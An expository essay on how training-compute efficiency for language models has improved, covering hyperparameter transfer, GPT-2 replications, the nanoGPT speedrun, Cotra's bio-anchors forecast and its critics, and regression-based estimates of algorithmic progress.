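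*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more reliable way to guess the best training settings for a large model. The method sets each layer's initial parameters and learning rate according to the network's width. Updates in every layer then have effects of similar size at any width, and the best settings stay nearly the same as the model grows. Developers can therefore search for settings on a small model and copy them to the large one.

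Yang and colleagues applied this to the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They searched for better settings on a model 168 times smaller, with about 40 million parameters, and the search used 7% as much compute as the full training run. The retuned model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings. On Kaplan and colleagues' scaling line, an improvement of that size would otherwise take about 1.6 times the compute. Across Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, the retuned model was comparable to OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter version, which needed 1.9 times the compute because it was larger and trained on the same number of tokens.

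The improvement varied by test. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the retuned model scored 72.0% without worked examples, compared with 66.7% for the rerun. On LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage, the retuned model scored lower than the rerun when given several worked examples, 74.7% compared with 77.1%.

The two models also differed in ways unrelated to tuning. The retuned model used relative attention, which takes account of the distance between tokens, but the rerun left it out by mistake. Yang and colleagues trained the retuned model with 32-bit arithmetic because of numerical failures, whereas the rerun used 16-bit, and they did not have the resources to repeat the rerun. The gain of 1.6 to 1.9 is therefore more likely to overstate the value of retuning than to understate it.

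If retuning had helped the full GPT-3 just as much, and if its effect were independent of the token split, the two corrections together would have cut training compute by a factor of 2.6 to 5. The true figure may be lower, since Porian and colleagues found that tuning helped less as their models grew. The estimate also relies on hindsight, because neither correction was available in 2020.

### GPT-3's budget five years later

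Comparing an older model with a newer one that used the same training compute shows the effect of everything else that changed. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but the newer one scores substantially higher on MMLU. Epoch AI converts this difference into compute using the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. The result implies that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

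Over five years, those rates compound to a factor of between 32 and about 3,000. Even the lower figure is more than six times what a better split and better tuning could have saved. Most of the difference between the two models must therefore come from later work on data, architecture and training for reasoning, and very little from OpenAI's inexperience with large runs in 2020. The conversion is rough, because MMLU was public for most of the period and developers could tune their models to it. It also counts any points gained from longer reasoning as a saving in training compute, because it uses a relationship fitted to non-reasoning models.

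Experience also saves labour. In 2025, members of the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 estimated that five to ten people could by then retrain a GPT-4-level model. This is good evidence that repeats are easier to organise, but it doesn't directly show that they need less compute, since a small team can still run a job that uses a lot of it.

### GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. Training took a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that it cost about $43,000. Karpathy's program nanochat can now train a model that matches GPT-2 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, in three hours on one machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. That costs $73, or about one six-hundredth as much. The table gives Byrnes's guess at how much of the saving came from each source, with the equivalent yearly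 rates.

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× |
| Software optimisation | 2.5× | 1.14× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.35× |
| Together | 600× | 2.49× |

The hardware figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 30% a year. The other figures are Byrnes's judgement of what could plausibly account for the rest, and he says he has not checked them in detail.

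The 600-fold fall in dollar cost reflects a much smaller reduction in training compute, because cheaper chips do not reduce the number of operations and software optimisation mostly makes a given chip perform them faster. FlashAttention, for example, is a more efficient way to carry out the attention step, and by itself it made some training set-ups three times as fast. Only better algorithms and better data reduce the operations needed for a given score. On Byrnes's split, they contribute a factor of 40, or about 1.7 a year. Excluding better data, the factor is 1.26 a year.

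The data factor also depends on the test. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit. Nanochat uses FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, and CORE tests knowledge and reasoning. Byrnes would expect this change in data to help a lot on such tasks, but it might help less, or not at all, with predicting ordinary web text.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) examines an earlier repeat. In 2024, Karpathy spent $672 to replicate the same GPT-2 model, as judged by accuracy on HellaSwag. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 in the drop in cost to cheaper hardware, about 3 to fewer operations, and the remaining factor of just over 2 to software that made better use of the chips. This division is uncertain, mainly because OpenAI did not report how many passes it made through its training text. Gundlach assumes ten but considers a number three times higher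 or lower possible, and concludes that the software share could be anything from negligible to fairly large.

Those repeated passes are an example of inefficiency in a first run. Gundlach thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently by gathering more text of the same quality and using each piece once. He estimates that better text, with the quantity held fixed, improved efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

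The cost fell another ninefold in the about two years between the 2024 replication and nanochat. New chips can explain little of this, since Gundlach's hardware comparison for 2024 already uses the H100. Part of the difference could come from the change of test from HellaSwag to CORE. The rest suggests that a small, cheap run can keep improving quickly if people can afford to repeat it many times.

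### The nanoGPT speedrun

In the nanoGPT speedrun, a competition that began in 2024, contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. In the main track, the model may use about 124 million parameters per token, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The starting program, another of Karpathy's GPT-2 replications, took about 45 minutes. Because the target, data and approximate model size are fixed, and contestants document every record, the competition shows the gains from repetition more clearly than a comparison of prices does.

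By 2026 the total gain was roughly 30-fold, which would cut the time to about a minute and a half. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the number of operations behind each record and found that it had fallen almost as much as the time. Other software improvements contributed only about 1.1×, perhaps because the starting program was already highly optimised. He also had an AI model, Claude, assign each record to a single category, and changes to the architecture contributed the most. Gundlach acknowledges that this classification is subjective, and some records combined several kinds of change. Most records were modest improvements on the previous one.

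Gundlach expects this competition to run out of improvements eventually, but progress had recently sped up when he wrote. He thought several more orders of magnitude were possible if contestants could make larger changes to the architecture.

Gundlach converts the gain into a rate of about 1.6× a year at fixed data and model size. He treats the starting program as typical of 2019 practice and spreads the improvement over the seven years to 2026. The contestants needed only about two years, a rate of more than 5× a year. The lower rate is the relevant one for forecasting the whole field. The higher rate shows how fast a group can improve one run when it can repeat the run cheaply and draw on several years of published ideas.

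The lower rate is close to the gain of 1.58× a year between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach interpolates from his and his colleagues' earlier experiments, for models trained with about 10¹⁸ operations. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because for 2019 to 2023, the years both estimates cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun rate implies 6.8×. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only in this competition or do not carry over to larger models, and that the experiments missed some real innovations.

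Counting the gain from better data would raise the rate. In Karpathy's replications, the smallest GPT-2 reached its original HellaSwag score with about a tenth of the tokens. Multiplying the speedrun gain by this factor of ten gives about 300× since 2019, or 2.2× a year. Both the tenfold factor and the total apply to one benchmark and one model size, and both include the benefit of avoiding repeated passes through the same text.

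A speedrun contestant can test an idea in minutes and discard it, but a laboratory cannot work this way on its largest run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. It can instead apply improvements found in smaller runs. The speedrun has a second track for a model of about 350 million parameters, and most of the progress there came in a single step, when contestants scaled up improvements from the smaller track. If this also works across larger differences in size, a first run at a new scale could be much less wasteful than the first attempt at a small one.

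Anthropic gives its models a similar exercise, speeding up the code that trains a small language model. The speed-up rose from about 3× in May 2025 to 52× in April 2026. These figures reflect the models' improvement as programmers more than any trend in training methods, and they depend heavily on how slow the starting code is. Byrnes guesses that optimisation might make an early, careless implementation 20 times faster, and that it could still yield about 3× many months later, after programmers had fixed some of the obvious problems. Optimisation also cannot take a chip beyond full use, so a laboratory with well-tuned code should not expect anything like 52×.

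### Training past the optimum

Some departures from 20 tokens per parameter are deliberate. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model needs fewer operations for every token it processes or generates, so developers who expect heavy use train small models on far more text than that ratio implies, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Chinchilla already had some of this advantage because it was a quarter of Gopher's size and needed correspondingly less compute to run.

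According to Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, GPT-3's compute is enough to train a model with about 16 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens, or roughly 200 tokens per parameter. If the formula holds at such a high ratio, the model would have the same loss as GPT-3 but cost about one-eleventh as much to run. A comparison of training compute and loss alone would show no improvement from the new recipe. Comparisons of released models at equal training compute can therefore understate how much recipes have improved, because developers have used part of the gain to make their models cheaper to run.

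## Forecasts from scaling plots compared with what happened

On the benchmarks that one forecaster tracked from 2020 to 2023, PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-3's results suggested for models with their size and training data. They should have scored higher if better architectures and algorithms make scaling curves underestimate progress, although the test could easily have missed a large gain. Better evidence that forecasts underestimate progress comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would transform society, which assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, much less than most later estimates.

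### From loss to benchmark scores

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden used the benchmark results of Brown and colleagues' eight models to project how larger models would score. He worked in two steps because Kaplan and colleagues' formulas predict loss rather than benchmark scores.

1. He grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled the scores, so that random guessing counted as 0% and his estimate of the best achievable score as 100%. He then plotted each category against the models' loss on GPT-3's validation text and extended the results with straight lines and S-shaped curves.
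2. He used Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to work out how many parameters, tokens and operations a model would need to reach each lower loss.

Finnveden plotted scores against loss. Plotting them against model size would have been simpler but would have understated the benefit of scaling, because all eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens. By the rule of the time, this was far too much data for the small models, which made them unusually good for their size. Finnveden's method assumes that two models with equal loss do equally well on benchmarks, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

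For the second step, he had to choose between two formulas from Kaplan and colleagues that contradict each other for very large models. He chose the one based on parameters and data because the other implied that models beyond about a trillion parameters would need less than one pass through their training text. Kaplan and colleagues had also published two sets of constants for the formula he chose, and switching between them changed his compute estimates by a factor of two to five.

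Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times as much compute, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020. He thought such scores were more likely than not with 100,000 to 1 million times as much. These figures assume no improvement in methods, which he considered separately. He wrote that he would not be surprised if methods became 10 to 100 times more efficient within five years, equivalent to a gain of 1.6 to 2.5 times a year. Because data might run short, he cut his cost estimate only about tenfold to account for both software improvements and bottlenecks.

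### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and took about eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3. Finnveden added it to his graph in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022). Google had not reported a comparable loss, so he used the old scaling formula to estimate one from PaLM's size and training data. A better training recipe should therefore have put PaLM's scores above the curve.

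PaLM's average score was right on the curve. It did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and worse on answering factual questions and completing passages. Finnveden had expected some algorithmic progress in two years, and PaLM's developers claimed to have made some, so he thought the result looked slightly below trend. One reason may be that Google had divided compute between parameters and tokens much as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, so PaLM, like GPT-3, was trained on too few tokens for its size.

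In May 2023 Finnveden added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. He first redrew the horizontal axis using Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which predicts that a given level of performance takes less compute, so the forecast became more optimistic before he added any new results. PaLM-2's size and the amount of its training data came from a press leak, and its average score was again close to the curve. For GPT-4 he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but OpenAI had published scores on only four of his more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 scored above the forecast on one, a set of school science questions, matched it on another and scored below it on two. Its average was on trend, and Finnveden thought he would have expected better, given algorithmic improvements and GPT-4's additional training after the main run.

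So there is no excess to explain. The only recipe improvement that clearly affects these graphs is the one Finnveden himself added when he changed the axis. The choice of curve, his guesses at the maximum scores, and the equal weight he gave to every category could each hide or create a modest gain.

The test was also weak, because the models had nearly reached the top of the scale. On the 2023 curves, going from 90% to 95% of the maximum takes roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. A tenfold gain in efficiency would raise a score in that range by two or three points, which is too small a change to detect reliably with four noisy benchmarks. Finnveden expected harder tests such as MMLU to be more informative, and the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b on MMLU showed a large gain.

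### Cotra's 30% a year

Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked when anyone could afford to train an AI system capable of transforming society. She estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then how much compute it would take to train a comparable neural network with 2020 methods. She lowered that requirement each year for algorithmic progress and compared it with the compute a project could buy as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. According to Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, the resulting forecast was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

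Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress, with a halving time of about two and a half years, or roughly 30% a year. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark like AlexNet's, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system. Such a system might also require separate advances in several areas, such as vision and language. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model, and she expected many readers to want a different number.

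Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, blames this number for most of the forecast's error. He cites a 2025 review by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's data and found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6-fold. Efficiency had improved by 200% a year. On a logarithmic scale, the low efficiency assumption accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Alexander attributes the rest to smaller errors in the same direction, including the omission of longer training runs.

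Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and the estimated requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. To close it between 2020 and 2052, effective compute must grow by an average of about 0.375 orders of magnitude a year. The table changes only the efficiency rate and holds growth in compute constant.

| Efficiency growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Cotra's assumption | 2052 |
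| 1.68× | Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 2045 |
| 1.84× | Threefold growth, less the part due to the transformer's steeper curve | 2043 |
| 3× | The rate Alexander uses | 2036 |

With threefold growth the median moves 16 years earlier, which fits Alexander's view that the forecast was more than a decade too late. Cotra's downward adjustment explains about seven of those years, and the other nine come from the source she started with. Alexander attributes those nine years to AlexNet having become an easy target. Efficiency improves faster on frontier tasks, where researchers have not yet found the obvious improvements.

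The 2036 date still rests on assumptions that favor his argument. It assumes that efficiency keeps tripling every year for 16 years, about 43-million-fold in total, and that none of the threefold rate depends on compute. Cotra's requirement was for 2020 methods, which already included transformers, so a rate that counts their advantage over older networks is too high for her model. With the 1.84 from the previous calculation for transformers, the correction is nine years.

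### Other reasons the date moved

Nobody has yet built the system Cotra was forecasting, so events can't have shown her median to be wrong. Alexander compares it with forecasters' current expectations, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s and could also be wrong. The assumption that efficiency improves by 30% a year is easier to judge because researchers have since estimated the rate, and most of their ranges start near or above 30%.

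Changing that assumption explains only part of the difference in dates. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI systems that speed up AI research, and his version predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Alexander reports that Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into it. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which seems to be the calculation Alexander means, attributes only part of that shift to Epoch AI's figures for compute and efficiency, which together move the date from 2040 to late 2034.

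The rest of the shift comes from an estimate in *Takeoff speeds update* that the best models of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, this lowers the effective compute needed for full automation from the 10³⁶ operations he had assumed to 2 × 10³². That change alone moves the date to 2032, so it matters more than the faster trends. The two changes together give late 2028, or around 2030 after allowing for slower growth in later years. The 2.5% figure is hard to check, and *Takeoff speeds update* gives a plausible range of 1% to 10%.

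Cotra's own revision also had more to do with other assumptions. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median to 2040 and listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. The first was that she had originally imagined a system that could do almost any job a remote worker can do, especially scientific research, but now thought a system that could automate most of the work of AI research would be enough.

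Cotra's second reason concerned the length of training tasks. Her model assumes that skills need more compute to train when their results take longer to appear. GPT-3 gets feedback on every token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second, whereas a system learning how to master new skills might need days of experience before anyone could tell whether a change had helped. By 2022 she thought the first transformative systems could do without this kind of learning, which made the long, compute-intensive tasks less relevant.

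Forecasters can disagree widely even with much the same evidence about efficiency. In *AI Timelines*, a later discussion, three forecasters estimated how long it would be until AI could do 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. The median was 4 years for Daniel Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Ege Erdil of Epoch AI.

Errors in a long chain of estimates sometimes cancel. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) calculates the error from multiplying five guesses, each off by about a factor of two in a random direction. The product is typically off by a factor of between four and five, but if all five guesses err in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 32. Alexander says that Cotra's smaller errors were all in the same direction.

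An error in a yearly rate is worse because it compounds. Using 1.3 instead of 3 makes effective compute too low by a factor of 65 after five years. Two critics noticed the weakness early. According to Alexander, the blogger Nostalgebraist remarked that Cotra had based this part of the forecast on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who correctly guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster, objected that the model used fixed values for such rates when it should have used ranges.

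### A better recipe that raised the requirement

Hoffmann and colleagues corrected how training compute is split between model size and data. This improvement lowers the compute needed for a given benchmark score in Finnveden's forecast but raises the compute needed for transformative AI in Cotra's.

The difference arises because Cotra sets the number of parameters by comparison with the brain and then asks how much data a network of that size should train on. She had assumed that data should grow as the 0.8 power of model size, based partly on Kaplan and colleagues' results. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should grow in direct proportion to model size. In the discussion of his PaLM update, Finnveden reported that putting the new rule into his copy of Cotra's model raised the median compute requirement by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. Another participant roughly estimated from published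 graphs that performance requiring 10²⁷ operations under the old rule would require 10²⁵ under the new one. Finnveden distrusted that figure because the graphs did not account for the contradiction between Kaplan and colleagues' formulas. Even so, the new rule clearly raised the compute estimate from Cotra's method and lowered the one based on performance.

A reader of Cotra's update objected that finding a better recipe can't make a goal harder to reach, since the old one still works. Others replied that it depends on the goal. The new recipe makes a given loss easier to reach, but training a brain-sized network in the best possible way now takes more compute. The objection seems right for a forecast of what AI will be able to do, because a developer cares about the ability and can reach it with a smaller model trained on more text.

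### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's whole approach. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a fictional dialogue that opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argues that the compute needed for general AI depends on the method, so nobody can know how much is needed before knowing the method. He considers the brain's computation a poor guide because developers will not build AI the way evolution built brains.

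Yudkowsky expected a change of method that would make Cotra's original calculation irrelevant. This is a stronger objection than saying that she chose too low a rate for yearly efficiency gains, which gradually reduce a known requirement. Alexander compares the change of method to the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build by 1920. In the dialogue, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy suggests treating the forecast as a soft upper limit on how long AI would take. But if new methods will predictably arrive sooner, a distribution centred on 2050 is too late even as a limit.

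Alexander thinks that no change of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had happened by early 2026, because AI had advanced mostly through more compute and measurable gains in efficiency. He still gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that AI would arrive before the 2050s, because either existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or people would find new ones. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* counts reasoning models as exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, since they get better results by spending more computation on each answer. A commenter replied that this soon costs more than hiring people, which limits how far it can replace larger training runs.

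Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to put less trust in a date calculated from one method, but it is hard to score because it gives the direction of the error and not its size. A threefold yearly gain in existing methods would have made Cotra's forecast too late even without a new paradigm.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* gives about 5 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5 and more than 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5. It attributes these figures to Epoch AI, but they come from a chatbot's answer, so they are only a rough guide.

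A forecaster who extended the curve for a single recipe would have expected GPT-5 to be slightly worse than GPT-4.5. On the earlier illustrative scale, where a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points, halving the compute lowers the score by 3 points. GPT-5 was the more capable model, which makes this the clearest case in this record of a compute-only forecast getting the direction wrong.

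If the compute figures are right, the compute-equivalent gain, as Davidson, Denain and colleagues define it, is more than 2, because the better model used less than half the compute. One pair of models is too little evidence for a yearly rate, since GPT-4.5's training run may have been unusually inefficient.

Part of the gain comes from longer reasoning, as with gpt-oss-20b, which takes more compute each time the model is run. The comparison also can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of better data or a better architecture, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published few details.

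### Forecasts that ran ahead

Including better algorithms can also make a forecast too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems that make rapid algorithmic progress and increasingly speed up AI research. According to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, Kokotajlo dropped Cotra's comparisons with biology and used his own estimates of the compute required. When Kokotajlo and colleagues graded *AI 2027* in 2026, they found that real progress had been slower than the scenario described.

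*Takeoff speeds update* is more explicit and sets out its assumptions for three scenarios. In the aggressive scenario, compute and efficiency keep growing at their recent rates, together multiplying effective compute by about twelve each year, and AI systems can do every economically useful task by the end of 2026. In October 2026 they were still far from that. The central scenario assumes a modest slowdown and puts full automation in 2028, while the conservative one puts it around 2036.

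Even if the aggressive scenario fails, efficiency may still have grown at least threefold a year, because the scenario also depends on other assumptions. It assumes that the models of 2024 could already automate 10% of AI research tasks, four times the central estimate. It also reduces the increase in effective compute needed to go from 1% to full automation from 6 orders of magnitude to 4.5. At twelvefold annual growth, that reduction makes the predicted date about 17 months earlier, so the date could be much too early even if every figure for compute and efficiency was correct.

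## Efficiency gains estimated from released models

To account for better recipes, a forecast needs a yearly rate of improvement, and most published rates come from comparing models released at different dates. The studies all find that the compute needed for a given performance falls severalfold a year, but their central estimates range from about 3× to about 60×. The estimates differ partly because of noise and partly because some studies measure how quickly later developers catch up with an existing model, while others measure how much the most capable models gain from better recipes.

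### Two ways to get a rate

One way to estimate efficiency gains is to track the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose a model released in early 2023 took 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 50 on a test, and two years later the model that scored 50 with the least training compute took 10²³. The requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. This method doesn't require a theory of how scores rise with compute, but it does require several models with nearly the same score and known training compute, which are scarce.

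The alternative is to fit a statistical model of performance to compute and date, which allows comparisons between models that differ in both. Suppose the leading model of early 2025 took 10²⁵ operations and scored 70. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points under a fixed recipe, compute explains 10 of the 20 extra points. Better recipes must account for the other 10, which are equivalent to another tenfold increase in compute, so the rate is again 3.2× a year. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumed slope. If tenfold compute adds only 5 points, recipes account for 15 points, equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in compute, and the rate is 32× a year.

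### Matching a fixed target

Hernandez and Brown started this work in 2020 by showing that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7× a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) quotes another of their results, in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, a faster rate of nearly 4× a year.

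Even within one task, the estimated efficiency gain depends on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated halving times for several levels of accuracy on image recognition. The last column converts them to yearly rates.

| Accuracy to match | Halving time in months | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 | 3.1× |
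| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

The last rate is plainly an artefact of measuring progress over a short period. When models have only recently reached a level, a modest saving a few weeks later becomes an enormous yearly rate. Among language models, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that this pair implies a 5¹²-fold gain a year, or about 240 million-fold.

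### Language models from 2012 to 2023

For language models, Ho and colleagues used the statistical approach. They collected results for more than 400 models, including 25 that they tested themselves, and 231 came with enough information to use. The tests were two collections of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older standard body of text. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula and let each parameter and each token count for more as time passes:

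$$L = \frac{A}{\left(N e^{nt}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{dt}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, and $n$ and $d$ are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and data. The equation leaves out the irreducible loss because the data used for the fit could not determine it. Compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so the two growth rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every $\ln 2/(n+d)$ years.

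The preferred version of the model gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.4×). Pooling the ten best of about 90 versions gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Versions in which the exponents change over time fit almost as well, so we cannot tell from these data whether better recipes shift the scaling curve sideways or make it steeper.

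The rate includes gains from better data, because cleaner text and better algorithms both reduce the number of tokens a model needs. It may be slightly too high if researchers adopted more favourable ways of running the tests over time. Epoch AI reports that the economist Parker Whitfill later found a bug in the code. Fixing it changed the numbers little, but a recalculation with updated data widened the interval to 1.5×–64× a year.

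### The 22,000-fold total

Ho and colleagues extend this trend to estimate that better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Any error in the rate compounds over the nine years. A halving time of exactly 8.4 months would give about 7,400×, and the ends of the confidence interval give 190× and 17 million×. The published figure apparently reflects the slightly faster pooled rate.

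No comparison in their data shows a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×. They point out that early researchers are unlikely to have trained models with very large amounts of compute, so there is no old model that a modern one could match with so much less compute. The lack of such a comparison is still a reason for caution, since some improvements help only in large models and others stop helping as models grow. Researchers later used experiments with small models to try to account for a gain of this size.

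Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying this by the efficiency gain from better methods shows that effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 58% of that growth and better methods for 42%.

Ho and colleagues also divided the credit for better predictions between scale and methods, using Shapley values, a game theory technique for causes that interact. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Greater scale alone would lower this to 40, better methods alone to 80, and both together to 30. Counting scale first credits it with 60 points and methods with 10, while counting methods first credits them with 20 and scale with 50. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving scale 55 points (79%) and methods 15 (21%).

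In the real data, larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and better methods for 5–40%, depending on the pair of models. Methods account for about 41% of the improvement from a recurrent network of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016, but only 7% of that from a transformer of 2018 to GPT-3. The share fell because developers increased compute even faster than methods improved, not because methods improved more slowly. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of improvement in methods to change in a particular year, the later rate was always at least slightly faster. A Shapley share depends on how much compute grew between the two models, so a forecaster cannot convert it into a yearly rate.

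The same data give rough estimates for individual innovations. Switching to transformers was equivalent to using about 7.2 times as much compute (interval 3.3 to 46), or to nearly two years of average progress. Epoch AI estimates that Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to how compute is divided between model size and training data was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress.

### Laboratories choose their compute

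The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objects that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that each chooses how much compute to use after seeing how its methods perform in smaller experiments.

If laboratories with better methods also train larger models, the regression attributes some of the gains from their methods to compute. It then overestimates the value of compute and underestimates yearly progress. If better methods instead let a laboratory lead with a smaller run, the errors are reversed. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible, because skill with data and skill with algorithms tend to go together, but a company that is already ahead has less reason to pay for a bigger run.

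The bias could be large. Whitfill simulated data with a true growth rate of 45% a year, using the dates and dataset sizes of the real models. The regression gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact estimates depend on how much Whitfill assumed laboratories differ.

Whitfill also gives a reason to suspect the published rate is too high. In controlled experiments, the exponent $\beta$ for training data is about 0.37, but the regression on released models put it at about 0.04. The estimated growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Correcting this would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to 6.3 years and reduce the gain from 2.7× a year to 1.12×.

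A correction of this size is hard to accept. The nanoGPT speedrun gained about 1.6× a year with data and model size fixed, though on a very small model. Also, the experimental exponent applies to the loss above an irreducible floor, while the other applies to the whole loss. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, the data penalty was 0.08 out of a total loss of 2.02. An exponent of 0.37 on that penalty would appear as an exponent of about 0.015 on the total loss, even without any selection by laboratories. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and acknowledges that the studies could differ for many other reasons. The direction of the bias is unknown, and a larger sample of the same kind would not remove it.

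### Estimates from general capability

In 2025 Ho and colleagues made a new estimate from the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They reduced the problem Whitfill describes by measuring the effect of compute only within families of models that share a recipe. Three of Meta's Llama families had enough data. On average, capability $C$ rose with training compute $F$ as

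$$C = 0.168 \ln F + b$$

where $b$ represents the quality of the recipe. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The gain is therefore $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6× a year.

Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year in total, which leaves about 0.25 units a year for compute. At the average slope, that corresponds to compute growing 4.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth for language models.

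The slope is the least certain part of the estimate. The Llama 2 models have a slope of 0.20, which implies an efficiency gain of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models have a slope of 0.12, which implies 20×. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to 1×–50×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they estimated the slope from all models with known compute, they got 0.22, which implies a gain of 2.7× to 3.5×. They expect this gain to be too low because larger models also tend to use newer training recipes. A regression on both compute and date gave 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×.

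Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizon. In their model,

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $g_Y$, $g_C$ and $g_A$ are the growth rates of the time horizon, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If $\gamma$ is known from models that share a recipe, growth in the horizon and in compute determines the growth in efficiency. They measured $\gamma$ in the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, mostly inferring time horizons from benchmark scores, and estimated a gain of about 3.5× a year. Epoch AI lists the result as 3×, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×. Two families are thin evidence, and the largest models fell somewhat below a straight line. Part of the reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text.

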